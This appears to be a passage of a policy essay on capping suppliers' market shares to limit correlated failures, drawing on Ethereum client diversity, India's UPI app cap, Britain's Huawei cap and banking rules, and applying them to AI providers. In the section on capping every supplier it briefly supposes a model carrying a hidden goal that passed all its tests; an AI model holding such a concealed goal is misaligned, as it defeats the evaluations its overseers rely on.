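Ethereum is a public ledger for digital money and contracts that no single company operates. People called validators deposit its currency, ether (ETH), and take turns adding blocks of transactions, while the others vote on whether to accept them. They run programs called clients, which separate teams have written to a common specification. Each validator needs a consensus client for voting, such as Prysm, Lighthouse or Teku, and an execution client for checking transactions, such as Geth, Nethermind or Besu. The network is in effect a huge N-version system in which the validators' choices determine each version's share.

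A block becomes final, meaning that the network treats it as permanent, once validators holding two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. That rule determines how large a client can safely become. Let *q* be the fraction of votes needed and *s* the share of the client that fails:

- If *s* is greater than 1 − *q*, the remaining validators can't reach *q*, and no more blocks become final.
- If *s* is at least *q*, the faulty client's validators can reach it by themselves, so they can finalise an invalid block.

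With *q* at two thirds, a fault in a client run by more than a third of the validators can stop final agreement, and a fault in one run by more than two thirds can make an error permanent. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, incident reports from the company that develops Prysm, gives the same two thresholds. A halt is the milder failure because the network can resume once the fault is fixed.

Changing the voting rule would reduce one danger but increase the other. If final agreement needed three quarters of the votes, a client would need a larger share to finalise an error, but a client with just over a quarter could halt the process.

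A cap of one third is therefore enough if only one client fails and every other validator is working. In practice some validators are always offline for unrelated reasons, and two clients may fail together. If *b* is the share already offline and *k* the number of clients that might fail at once, the largest safe cap is

*c* = (1 − *q* − *b*) / *k*

With 5 per cent offline, the cap drops to about 28 per cent when allowing for one failure, so the network needs at least four clients. Allowing for two failures at once lowers the cap to about 14 per cent and raises the minimum to eight clients.

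#### A failure that stayed within the limit

On 4 December 2025, shortly after an upgrade called Fusaka, nearly all the computers running Prysm became overloaded. They were receiving votes that referred to an out-of-date block, and Prysm checked each one by rebuilding an earlier state of the ledger. Some machines tried to do this more than 700 times at once. The faulty code had run on test networks for a month, but nothing there had triggered the fault.

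Voting participation fell to 75 per cent, about eight percentage points above the level needed to finalise blocks, so the network never stopped finalising them. Over roughly four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 blocks went missing and validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards. Prysm's developers found that users could fix the problem by changing one setting, and participation was back above 95 per cent by 7:12 UTC. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) counts the incident among the largest disruptions since Ethereum adopted its present voting system.

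According to Offchain Labs, ordinary users noticed no effect because the network ran a variety of clients. The margin was not large, though. If Prysm had still run on about 33 per cent of the network, as it had in May 2023, its failure would have taken Ethereum to the edge of the threshold.

#### When two clients failed together

That is roughly what happened in May 2023, except that it involved Teku as well as Prysm. On 11 May and again the next day, both became overloaded while checking old votes, much as Prysm did by itself two and a half years later. Participation fell to 40 per cent on the first day, when final agreement stopped for about 25 minutes, and to 31 per cent on the second, when it stopped for nearly an hour.

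The votes that caused the trouble were valid. Some clients, including Lighthouse, sent them whenever the execution client they depended on stopped responding. So the ordinary behaviour of one program overloaded two others, which can only happen when different programs have to work together. AI systems from different companies could fail in a similar way when they negotiate or trade with one another, and a cap would make each system interact with more unfamiliar ones.

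Lighthouse kept working because it discarded the old votes. Offchain Labs accepted that this was the better choice on those two days, but noted that it would have caused problems if the network had split into rival branches, which Prysm was built to track. Part of the network kept running because the two teams had prepared for different emergencies.

At the worst point, more than two thirds of the votes were missing, but no error became final because the overloaded clients had stopped voting instead of voting for an invalid block. A large share is most dangerous when the faulty systems keep working and all give the same wrong answer.

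#### When three clients shared a wrong setting

This more dangerous kind of failure occurred on Holesky, a network where developers test changes to Ethereum without real money. On 24 February 2025, shortly after an upgrade, Geth, Nethermind and Besu all accepted an invalid block. Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* explains that all three had the wrong address for the contract that receives validators' deposits. Developers found the cause within an hour, but the network then went a long time without final agreement.

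Three teams had written the three programs separately, but a one-third cap on each would not have prevented the Holesky failure, because the mistake was in a setting that all three needed. For that fault they were a single system, whatever their shares. Four companies' lending models would fail in the same way if they all loaded a faulty table from one credit bureau. Prysm's fault in December 2025, by contrast, was in code that only Prysm ran, so the limit on its share also limited the damage.

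### How far a voluntary limit can go

No rule prevents every validator from choosing the same client. Ethereum relies on persuasion, helped by a website that publishes estimates of each client's share. Validators also have a financial reason to avoid the most popular client. If a client with less than a third of the network fails, its users miss some rewards, but if a larger one fails and final agreement stops for long enough, the network begins to take part of the absent validators' deposits. The penalty grows the longer the halt lasts. In the second incident of May 2023, these penalties totaled about 28 ETH.

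This gives operators a financial reason to avoid failing at the same time as others. A regulator could try something similar with AI by making fines for an outage rise with the number of customers affected at once. However, the incentive is weak if people think a failure is unlikely, and Ethereum's record is mixed. Prysm's share has fallen since 2023, but Lighthouse's has grown well past a third. Offchain Labs cited an estimate from 12 December 2025 that put Lighthouse above 56 per cent, and called this dangerously close to the level at which a bug could finalise an invalid chain. If Lighthouse had failed that month instead of Prysm, the network would have stopped reaching final agreement.

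Offchain Labs partly blamed its own confusing instructions during the outage for Lighthouse's lead. Lighthouse had also stayed up in May 2023 and December 2025, so switching to it was a sensible choice for a validator. Every failure of a smaller client gives its users a reason to move to the leader, and an appeal to the common good has to overcome that incentive.

The client shares are uncertain. Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* covers only validators who used the company's service. It found that Lighthouse was involved in 69 per cent of slots (turns at adding a block), up from at most 51 per cent at the start of the year. About a third of those slots came from validators whose software consults several clients. These validators may be able to carry on when one client fails, so counting them as Lighthouse users overstates the network's dependence on Lighthouse.

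### Finding the threshold in other domains

Ethereum's designers wrote its failure threshold into the rules, so anyone can calculate a safe share. In most decision domains, somebody would have to estimate the threshold. Suppose the hospitals in a region use AI to read scans, and their radiologists could read a fifth of the scans themselves if the software failed. With a cap of 20 per cent, the radiologists could cover the failure of any one supplier. If two suppliers might fail together, the cap would have to be 10 per cent, and the region would need at least ten suppliers.

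The calculation requires a threshold to stay below, so it doesn't work where harm rises in proportion to the number of bad decisions, as it may with wrongly refused loans. A threshold may also depend on how long a disruption lasts, since radiologists who can cover a fifth of the scans for a day may not be able to do so for a month.

There may not be ten good suppliers of scan-reading software, but the hospitals could also stay below the threshold without a lower cap, by training more staff or keeping a second system ready. If they doubled the number of scans they could handle without the failed software, the regulator could double the cap.

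## Two caps with a number: payment apps in India and Huawei in Britain

Ethereum's developers can only recommend a limit on each client's share, but India's payments body and the British government imposed numerical caps. India capped each payment app's share at 30 per cent and has postponed the deadline twice. Britain capped Huawei's share at 35 per cent, then decided within six months to remove Huawei altogether. These cases show how hard it is to keep a cap in place, but they can't show whether a cap makes failures less severe.

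### India's 30 per cent limit

People in India use the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) to send money between bank accounts by phone. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), an umbrella organisation for the country's retail payments, runs the central system. Customers reach it through an app from a bank or from a technology company that works with a bank. The most popular apps are PhonePe, which belongs to Walmart, and Google Pay. UPI carried 23.2 billion payments in May, or about 750 million a day, according to Business Today's *UPI processed 23.2 billion transactions in May* (2026).

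On 5 November 2020, when UPI was handling 2 billion transactions a month, NPCI announced that no third-party app could carry more than 30 per cent of UPI transactions. Under NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020), an app's share is based on the number of payments, whatever their value. It covers the preceding three months on a rolling basis, so one busy week doesn't put an app in breach. The rule took effect on 1 January 2021, but existing apps over the limit had two years to comply.

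NPCI justified the cap by citing "risks in the UPI ecosystem", but did not specify the risks or explain why it chose 30 per cent. In its *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021), which sets out how the cap would work, the main purpose is to give new companies a chance to grow, and "concentration risk" appears only as a reason for possibly extending the cap to other kinds of company. A spokesperson for Paytm, a smaller competitor with an interest in the matter, said more directly in The News Minute's *NPCI issues guidelines for capping market share of UPI apps at 30%* that the decision would keep UPI payments from becoming dependent on any one company.

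#### Warnings, refusals and exemptions

An app gets a first warning when its share reaches 25 per cent. Above 27 per cent it gets a second warning and must show NPCI what it is doing to stay under the cap, such as reducing promotions or cashback offers. Above 30 per cent it must stop accepting new users.

Existing users keep the app and can register again if they change phones. NPCI wanted to avoid declining their payments, so it relies on new users joining through other apps to bring the app's share down. Anyone the app turns away would see a message with its market share, the NPCI rule as the reason, and a note that they will be told when they can join.

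An app can ask for an exemption of up to six months, which NPCI can extend. During that time, the app may accept up to half of the people who apply. If its share still doesn't fall, NPCI can fine the company or block new registrations from the central system.

The counting rules make the cap hard to avoid. Each payment counts once, toward the payer's app. Large apps connect to UPI through several banks, and NPCI adds up an app's payments across all of them, much as a provider cap on AI would count all of a company's models together. NPCI can apply these rules because nearly every payment passes through its own system, an advantage a regulator of AI decisions would lack.

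#### Two extensions and probably a third

On 2 December 2022, four weeks before the first deadline, NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) extended the deadline to 31 December 2024. NPCI wrote that digital payments still had great potential and that other companies needed time to expand. At the end of 2024 it extended the deadline again, to 31 December 2026, citing only "various factors", as Electronic Payments International reported. This was the second extension, though some news outlets called it the third.

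As of 30 November 2026, NPCI had not moved the deadline again. *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (Business Standard, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said a third extension was likely, though probably a shorter one. NPCI might also raise the cap, but one of these people doubted that PhonePe would willingly shrink even to 40 per cent.

In October 2026 PhonePe carried 45.1 per cent of payments and Google Pay 31.9 per cent, down from 47.7 and 37.4 per cent two years earlier. Together the two apps contributed 0.37 to the HHI in 2024 and 0.31 in 2026. Under a 30 per cent cap, the HHI for the whole market could be at most 0.28.

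Vishwas Patel, chair of the Payments Council of India, an industry body, predicted in 2024 that the market would solve the problem within two years. He said in Deccan Chronicle's *NPCI extends 30% UPI market share deadline for 3rd party apps* that blocking the growth of the leading apps was "not the right strategy". His prediction was partly right. At the pace of the past two years, Google Pay's share would fall below 30 per cent in about eight months, but PhonePe's would take more than eleven years. The threat of a cap may have contributed to the decline by giving the leaders less reason to chase new customers, but nobody has separated that effect from ordinary competition.

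### Why India has not enforced the limit

By 2021 customers could choose from more than 50 UPI apps, but PhonePe and Google Pay each had over 40 per cent of the market that year, and together they still had about 85 per cent in late 2024. Habit probably explains much of this, since people used to an app that works have little reason to look for another. NPCI's procedure would not change those habits, because it restricts only new users.

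Halting registrations would therefore work slowly. If PhonePe's existing customers use UPI as much as everybody else and keep doing so, the number of UPI users would have to grow by half before PhonePe's share fell from 45.1 to 30 per cent. PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, put the number of users at 450 million in October 2026, so about 225 million more people would have to join, all through other apps.

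Turning people away also conflicts with NPCI's goal of a billion payments a day. Someone turned away from the app their family uses may keep paying in cash. Nigam argues that his company's size does not deter competitors, because any of them can pursue the 600 million people who have yet to sign up.

Those competitors have had little money to do it with. Shops paid no fee on UPI payments, and Inc42's *Transaction Cap On UPI Apps* argued in 2020 that apps therefore had little incentive to innovate. In September 2026 NPCI set a fee of 0.4 per cent on some merchant payments above 2,000 rupees. It then postponed the fee until after Diwali, according to Hindustan Times' *National Payments body pushes UPI merchant discount rate implementation till after Diwali* (2026). Shops were still not paying it at the end of November. One of Business Standard's sources said the decision on the cap would have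 been easier with the fee in place.

The fee may not help smaller apps much. Business Today's *The Rs 606 problem* (2026) reported that the fee would apply to almost nothing people in India buy. If apps earn in proportion to the payments they carry, PhonePe would also collect nearly half of the money and could spend it on keeping its lead.

For years, NPCI let the two leading apps grow freely but restricted WhatsApp Pay, a potential competitor with a very large messaging service behind it. WhatsApp Pay could add users only in phases until NPCI lifted that limit in 2024, when it also extended the deadline for the cap.

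#### Are payment apps interchangeable?

Rahul Chari, PhonePe's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Business Standard that systemic risk was "a solved engineering problem" because customers can switch UPI apps. If PhonePe fails, they can install a competitor's app and pay from the same bank account. This argument is stronger for payments than for AI, since any app can make the same payment, but two models may produce different decisions on the same loan application. Because the apps are interchangeable, India's cap doesn't provide the kind of benefit that a polyculture might bring to job applicants.

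But the argument depends on the other apps having spare capacity. If PhonePe stopped working and all its customers switched, the other apps would have to handle 82 per cent more payments than usual. With PhonePe at 30 per cent, the increase would be 43 per cent. Many customers would also have to install and register a new app at once, unless they already had a second one. NPCI could reduce the danger without a cap by requiring apps to prove that they can handle a sudden surge in payments.

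A cap on apps does not protect against a failure of the central system. If NPCI's servers failed, payments would stop in nearly every app, whatever its share. Similarly, a single wrong setting brought down three Ethereum clients on a test network.

### Britain's 35 per cent limit on Huawei

Britain's cap applied to telecoms equipment suppliers that the government distrusted, above all the Chinese company Huawei. Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab told the House of Commons on 28 January 2020 that such "high risk vendors" could have at most 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of new 5G mobile and full-fibre broadband networks, and no part in the most sensitive functions (*Foreign Secretary's statement on Huawei*).

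A mobile network has two main parts. The access network consists largely of base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones. The core identifies customers and directs their calls and data. Detailed advice from NCSC (2020), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, applied the cap in three ways:

- In 5G access networks, a high-risk supplier's equipment could carry at most 35 per cent of an operator's traffic and stand at no more than 35 per cent of its base station sites.
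- In full-fibre networks, it could serve at most 35 per cent of the homes and other premises that the network passed.
- For other permitted functions, the supplier could provide at most 35 per cent of each type of equipment.

Counting both sites and traffic matters because a base station in a city centre carries far more data than one in a village. A cap on sites alone would have let Huawei supply all the busiest ones. An AI regulator might similarly need to count the most important decisions separately from the total.

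Britain's cap on Huawei applied to each operator's network, so unlike a cap on the whole market, it would have kept every operator from depending on Huawei for more than about a third of its 5G access network. But the limit on sites was counted across an operator's sites nationwide, so an operator could still have used Huawei for every base station in one region.

#### Why a third of the access network but none of the core

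The NCSC had several reasons for distrusting Huawei. Chinese law could compel the company to act against Britain, and the NCSC believed that the Chinese state had carried out cyber attacks on British targets. Huawei's engineering was also poor. An oversight board raised serious concerns about it in 2018 and found "no material progress" a year later.

Despite this, the government did not ban Huawei at first, because Britain had only two other major suppliers for key parts of its networks, Nokia and Ericsson. Raab called the lack of choice a "market failure". The NCSC described the 35 per cent cap as a balance between the risk from Huawei and the need for a variety of suppliers, but its advice gives no calculation for the number.

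The NCSC thought the risk from Huawei equipment in the network core was unmanageable at any share. A saboteur who controls some base stations can cut off the phones connected to them, but one who controls a core function may be able to disrupt the whole network. A share cap would do just as little to reduce the risk from an AI system that holds the passwords to an organisation's other systems.

The NCSC also told operators never to use two high-risk suppliers in one network. Otherwise an operator could have bought 35 per cent of its equipment from each of two Chinese companies and left 70 per cent of its network exposed to the same government. The same reasoning supports capping the share of each AI model family as well as each provider.

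The NCSC's advice was not legally binding, although the government promised legislation. Earlier voluntary limits had worked badly. Tech Monitor reported that Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, wrote that operators who followed its advice were "putting themselves at a commercial disadvantage", and that he called this unsustainable. An operator that pays for extra security bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the country.

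### From a cap to a ban

On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, which made it very unlikely that the company could keep using American technology to design and produce its chips. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products with unfamiliar tools, making the products much harder, and perhaps impossible, to check. On 14 July the NCSC told operators not to buy any 5G equipment affected by the sanctions. The government then set a timetable to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

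The cap had been government policy for five and a half months. The NCSC still advised operators above 35 per cent to get down to that level within three years, as a step towards removal.

The NCSC abandoned the cap because it doubted that specialists could inspect Huawei's new equipment, not because 35 per cent had proved too high. The cap had always depended on a plan for managing the risk, which required inspections of Huawei's products, so limiting the amount of equipment no longer seemed enough. A cap on a distrusted AI provider could fail in the same way if the provider stopped giving evaluators access to its models.

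### Two suppliers instead of three

Removing Huawei made operators more dependent on Nokia and Ericsson. Later in 2020 the UK Government called this reliance "an intolerable resilience risk". The responsible minister defended the ban in the foreword to the government's *5G Diversification Strategy*, but accepted that it could leave Britain with too few suppliers. A parliamentary committee thought the strategy had come too late to prevent this, according to the law firm Wiggin's *House of Commons Science and Technology Committee publishes report highlighting the risks*.

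Four years later the Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Council (2024), an independent group that advised ministers, found that the market for 5G access equipment had become more concentrated and that Ericsson had replaced Huawei as the largest supplier. The council expected little improvement within five years unless the government did more, because most operators had just bought equipment and would not make large purchases again soon. Ministers accepted in the UK Government's *Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Advisory Council Report Government response* (2025) that removing high-risk suppliers had worsened concentration in the short term.

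Three equal suppliers give an HHI of 0.33, and two give 0.5. Britain's 35 per cent cap would have been just workable if applied to all three suppliers, since together they could have served up to 105 per cent of the market. With only two suppliers remaining, it would have left 30 per cent of the market without equipment.

The ban was only one cause of the shortage. Low profits and high research costs had been driving telecoms suppliers out of business or into mergers for years. Most British operators also came to rely on Ericsson for the mobile core, where no rule limited a trusted supplier's share. Those purchases were recent, so in 2025 the government expected the dependence to last at least five more years.

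Trusted suppliers can still cause large failures. In 2021 an error in an Ericsson software update caused a widespread outage at Rogers, a Canadian mobile operator. Distrusted countries can also attack a network without having supplied any of its equipment. Raab told Parliament that the most serious recent attack on British telecoms had come from Russia, whose companies supplied none of the equipment.

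Britain therefore reduced the risk of sabotage by a supplier but increased the harm that an ordinary fault at Nokia or Ericsson could do. Ministers thought this worthwhile. The government estimated that removing Huawei from all types of network would cost the industry £2 billion. British operators had to pay this themselves, whereas American operators received public money for the same work.

#### What the search for a third supplier achieved

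The government's main remedy was Open RAN, a way of building radio access networks from parts that connect through common standards. An operator can then combine one company's radios with another's software, which should make it easier for new suppliers to enter the market. *Open Networks Research and Development Fund* (2026), a page from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, describes a £250 million fund for this work. The ministry's earlier evaluation, *Open Networks Programme* (2024), gives a total of £295.5 million for 11 sub-programmes.

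The funding led to a good deal of testing. Digital Catapult's *SONIC Labs* (2026) reports 82 product tests over four years at one publicly funded laboratory. All four mobile operators took part in trials, and Vodafone found that Open RAN was reaching the performance of ordinary equipment, even in crowded places.

Few operators have moved Open RAN from trials to large networks. In 2025, Vodafone was the only British operator using it commercially, with a target of 2,500 sites by 2027, according to Total Telecom's *Digital Catapult draws in more vendors for Open RAN testing*. Its early partner was Samsung, which could have become the third big supplier. But after Vodafone's British business merged with a competitor, the resulting company, VodafoneThree, dropped Samsung and gave most of a £2 billion upgrade to Ericsson and Nokia. Fierce Network's *What does VodafoneThree's latest deal mean for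 open RAN?* called this a significant loss for the companies trying to break into the market.

Open standards also don't guarantee a variety of suppliers. In the United States, AT&T planned to carry 70 per cent of its traffic on equipment capable of Open RAN by 2026, but Ericsson led the $14 billion project. If Ericsson stops supplying the network, open standards make it easier to repair with another company's parts. But while the network still runs on Ericsson's software, a fault in that software can spread just as widely as before.

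British operators have endorsed a target to carry 35 per cent of their combined traffic over open equipment by 2030. The target is separate from the Huawei cap, and an operator could meet it by buying everything from Ericsson. The programme has not yet given Britain a third large supplier of 5G access equipment, though it may still turn out better than it looks, and a final evaluation is due in 2029 or 2030. A regulator that plans to cap an AI provider at 30 per cent should not assume that public money will quickly produce the other three providers it needs.

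### Capping a market early or late

By the time NPCI set its cap, hundreds of millions of people had a favourite payment app or soon would. To comply immediately, PhonePe and Google Pay would have to give up 17 per cent of all UPI payments, or almost 4 billion a month at May's volume.

Each delay made the problem larger. In late 2020 an app with 40 per cent of the market was about 200 million payments a month over the limit. By 2026 PhonePe was over by about 3.5 billion a month. Long grace periods may encourage this growth, because an app that expects another extension has no reason to slow down, and every customer it adds makes enforcement more disruptive.

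Britain set its limit while operators were still building their 5G and full-fibre networks, so they could meet much of it through future purchases, and customers did not have to change phones or networks. Even so, the cap came late for operators that already used a lot of Huawei equipment. According to TelcoTitans' *All National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) articles*, O2, unlike its main competitors, avoided expensive replacements because it had long bought from Ericsson and Nokia. Early 5G networks also had to work closely with existing 4G equipment, which limited operators' choice of supplier.

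Besides timing, the two cases differed in whose choices had to change. The British government had to influence a small number of companies with professional buyers, while NPCI had to change the habits of 450 million people. A cap on the models that banks use for lending would resemble the British case, because a regulator could tell each bank what to buy. A cap on the chatbots people consult about their health would be more like the Indian one.

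Capping a market from the start is impractical because the first supplier has 100 per cent of it. An early cap may also hold back the best product before anyone knows which one it is. A regulator could announce the limit in advance and apply it once the market reached a certain size. Suppliers could then plan for it, and customers would not have to give up something they already relied on.

When buyers sign long contracts, the best time to act is just before a round of purchases. Britain missed that moment in the mobile core, where operators committed to one supplier for years while the government concentrated on base stations.

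### Capping every supplier or a distrusted one

A cap on every supplier doesn't require the regulator to know which one will fail. This matters most for faults nobody suspects, such as a software bug at a respected company or a hidden goal in a model that passed all its tests. Britain's cap on Huawei offered no protection against a fault at Ericsson, which grew by taking customers Huawei lost.

But a general cap falls on companies that are large because people like their products, and both the companies and their customers will probably resist it. NPCI has never accused PhonePe of doing anything wrong, which makes it harder to justify turning away someone who wants the app. The British government could point to specific evidence against Huawei, which made its cap easier to defend, but critics could ask why a company too dangerous for the core should have any of the network.

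The number of suppliers also limits how low a general cap can go. India has plenty of apps that could grow, so a general cap of 30 per cent is at least feasible there. Britain has two large suppliers of 5G access equipment, so it can't set a general cap below 50 per cent. The NCSC came close to that limit in its long-standing advice for 4G networks. It told operators always to use two suppliers in the access network and expected a roughly equal split between them, whether or not it distrusted either one.

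## Banking: size limits, exposure limits and critical technology suppliers

American law stops a bank from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. An international standard limits how much a bank can lend to one borrower. In Britain and the European Union, regulators supervise the technology companies that many banks depend on, but don't limit their market shares. The deposit limit looks most like an AI share cap because it sets a maximum market share for every bank. However, a bank can lawfully grow past that limit by attracting customers.

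### The American limits on bank mergers

The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 let American banks expand across state lines. It also barred regulators from approving an interstate merger if the resulting bank would control more than 10 per cent of all deposits at insured institutions in the United States. A separate 30 per cent limit applies within each state, though a state can waive it.

The national limit originally covered mergers between banks but not those involving savings associations, which also take deposits. Congress closed that gap in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A cap on AI systems would have a similar gap if it covered chatbots but not other software that uses the same models.

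Section 622 of Dodd-Frank added a limit based on liabilities, roughly what a company owes. A financial company may not take over another company if its liabilities would then exceed 10 per cent of those of all financial companies. This limit covers companies that owe large sums but take few deposits. For American companies, the law calculates liabilities by weighting assets for risk and subtracting capital, so a company with riskier assets counts as larger. An AI regulator could likewise give more weight to decisions that could do more damage.

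Both limits apply only when one company takes over or merges with another. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, held more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits by 2023, but no regulator could use the deposit limit to make it shrink. It could keep opening branches and accepting new customers, even if its share reached 20 per cent.

#### First Republic

On 1 May 2023, California's regulator closed First Republic, a large bank, after customers had withdrawn their money in a panic. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, sold most of the bank to JPMorgan the same day. JPMorgan took on about $92 billion of deposits, adding roughly 4 per cent to the $2.4 trillion it already had.

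The deposit limit would normally have barred JPMorgan from buying First Republic, but it has an exception for failing banks. Section 622 also has one, which requires the Federal Reserve's written consent. First Republic was the second-largest bank failure in American history. JPMorgan also bought the largest, Washington Mutual, in 2008.

The exception is reasonable because a quick sale lets customers keep using their accounts, and the FDIC generally has to choose the solution that costs its insurance fund least. But the banks that can afford to buy a large competitor over a weekend are often the biggest, so a crisis can increase concentration permanently. An AI share cap with an emergency clause would carry the same risk, because if a provider collapsed, its customers might move to the market leader and stay there. A regulator could reduce that risk by setting a deadline for the leader to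 come back under the cap.

#### A merger limit for AI providers

A limit on mergers would have far fewer drawbacks than an ordinary share cap, because it would not force anyone to use a less accurate model or leave decisions without a supplier. It would also do much less to limit concentration, since AI providers can gain share by winning customers. A company that already served 60 per cent of a decision domain could keep that share and continue to grow.

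The rule would still stop a dominant provider from buying the competitors that a polyculture needs, but it might be easy to avoid if it covered only formal takeovers. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to license its technology without buying the company.

The American limits never require a bank to turn customers away, as India's cap on payment apps would if NPCI enforced it.

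### Limiting each bank's exposure to one borrower

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards for national regulators to adopt. Since 2019 its standard on large loans has limited a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25 per cent of the bank's core capital. Core capital, officially called Tier 1, is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, and it absorbs losses while the bank stays in business. The limit is 15 per cent when both the lender and the borrower are among the world's most systemically important banks.

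A bank with £40 billion of core capital can lend at most £10 billion to one company. If the company goes bankrupt and repays nothing, the bank loses a quarter of its core capital but can probably survive. The limit depends on how much the lender can afford to lose, not on the borrower's market share.

The limit on a bank's exposure to a single borrower protects each bank separately. If twenty banks with £40 billion of core capital each lend £10 billion to the same property company, they all obey the limit, although the company owes £200 billion in total. Its collapse could cost all twenty banks a quarter of their core capital on the same day.

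#### How every bank could comply and still share a supplier

An AI version would limit how much each institution relies on one provider. Suppose a country has twenty banks, and loan approvals make up a quarter of each bank's AI decisions. The regulator forbids any bank to send more than 25 per cent of its AI decisions to one provider. Every bank could still use the same provider for all its AI loan approvals without exceeding the limit, and that provider would then make every AI loan decision in the country.

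The regulator can prevent this by applying the limit separately to each decision domain. A provider's share of all loan approvals is the average of its shares at the individual banks, weighted by how many decisions each bank makes. If the provider's share is at most 25 per cent at every bank, its share of the whole domain can't exceed 25 per cent.

A limit on each bank is therefore stricter than a market-wide share cap. Under a market-wide cap of 25 per cent, five of the twenty banks could rely entirely on one provider and stop lending when it failed. With a limit on each bank, the same failure would affect all twenty, but each would keep three quarters of its loan decisions running. The limit on each bank is better if staff can handle the missing quarter, but worse if the danger is a leak of confidential data, because the provider would then hold information from twenty banks instead of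 five.

Every bank would also need at least four suppliers in each domain, which might be reasonable for JPMorgan but not for a small lender. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), almost half of firms had ten or fewer AI systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If the regulator counted systems instead of decisions, a firm with ten could buy at most two from any one provider. A firm with three couldn't comply unless it built them itself, because each system would be a third of its total. The rule would need an exemption for small firms, and many exempt firms might choose the same supplier.

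#### Measuring the limit against the backup

A rule closer to Basel's would limit a bank's reliance on a provider to the work the bank could handle without it. For hospitals, the cap could similarly be the number of scans their radiologists can read themselves.

This version would make backup capacity valuable to each bank, but it would allow a monoculture. If all twenty banks had a complete backup, they could all use the same provider for everything. An outage would then do little harm, because the banks would notice it and switch. But a biased model could keep rejecting the same applicants at every bank until someone discovered the bias and the banks switched.

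#### Connected borrowers and unknown ones

The Basel standard also requires banks to count two companies as one borrower if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would probably cause trouble at the other. Without that rule, a bank could lend the maximum to each of a company's subsidiaries, even though they might fail together.

The same test would suit model families, though it is harder to apply to AI than to loans, because companies publish accounts but often don't disclose how they trained their models.

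Basel also has a rule for holdings a bank can't identify. A bank that invests in a fund must generally find out what the fund owns, except for small holdings. It must add together everything it can't identify and treat the total as a loan to one "unknown client", with the usual 25 per cent limit. An AI regulator could similarly treat all software whose vendors don't disclose the underlying model as coming from a single provider. Vendors would have a good reason to name the model, since banks could buy only a limited amount of software from those that refused.

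### Supervising suppliers without limiting their shares

The European Union considered numerical limits on technology suppliers and decided against them. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their dependence on technology. In recital 67, part of the law's explanatory introduction, the European Union (2022) avoided "rigid caps" because they "might hinder the conduct of business and restrain the contractual freedom" of the firms involved. It preferred a flexible and gradual approach and called strict limits inappropriate "at this stage", which leaves room to reconsider.

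The recital contains no estimate of what a cap would cost. The concern about contractual freedom is reasonable, since a bank usually knows better than a regulator which software suits it. But the bank has little reason to consider the wider disruption if many others use the same supplier, and DORA addresses this only indirectly. Before signing an important contract, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies heavily on it. The firm must also weigh alternatives, such as another supplier, but doesn't have to choose one.

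DORA also puts the most important suppliers under the direct supervision of European authorities, which designate them as critical, inspect them and recommend improvements. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, the selection factors included how important each supplier was to the financial system and how easily customers could replace it. If a critical supplier doesn't fix a serious problem, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of its service. Regulators could therefore cut a supplier's share drastically, but only after finding a specific risk.

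Britain has a similar system, called the critical third parties regime. The Treasury decides which suppliers it covers, and the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervise them. The regulators can demand information from a supplier, assess how well it would cope with disruption, and make rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

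| Regime | Date | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EU | November 2025 | 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP |
| UK, first group | July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| UK, second group | November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

The EU's 19 suppliers also include the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Wraight (2026) describes Britain's second group in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The British government expects the number of designations to stay small, although the law sets no maximum.

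#### Whether the lists cover AI developers

Neither the EU's 2025 list nor the British one includes a company that specialises in developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models, but the British government designated them as cloud companies. British supervision covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so regulators don't necessarily examine a listed company's models.

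In April 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not promising to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Treasury designated the four cloud companies three months later.

Adding OpenAI or Anthropic to the regime would leave another gap. The regime covers only the resilience of a supplier's services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. A lending model that runs without interruption but wrongly rejects the same people at every bank could easily pass a resilience test. Banks remain responsible for checking the models they use, but each bank sees only its own decisions.

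Supervision could do more to prevent outages than a cap could. A regulator could require suppliers to release updates in stages, as CrowdStrike promised to do after its outage. But the regulator first has to pick the right companies to supervise, and CrowdStrike is on neither list.

A supplier can also diversify its own infrastructure. Form3, which processes payments for banks, runs its service on several companies' clouds at the same time, so it can keep working if one cloud fails. A fault in Form3's own software could still affect all its customers.

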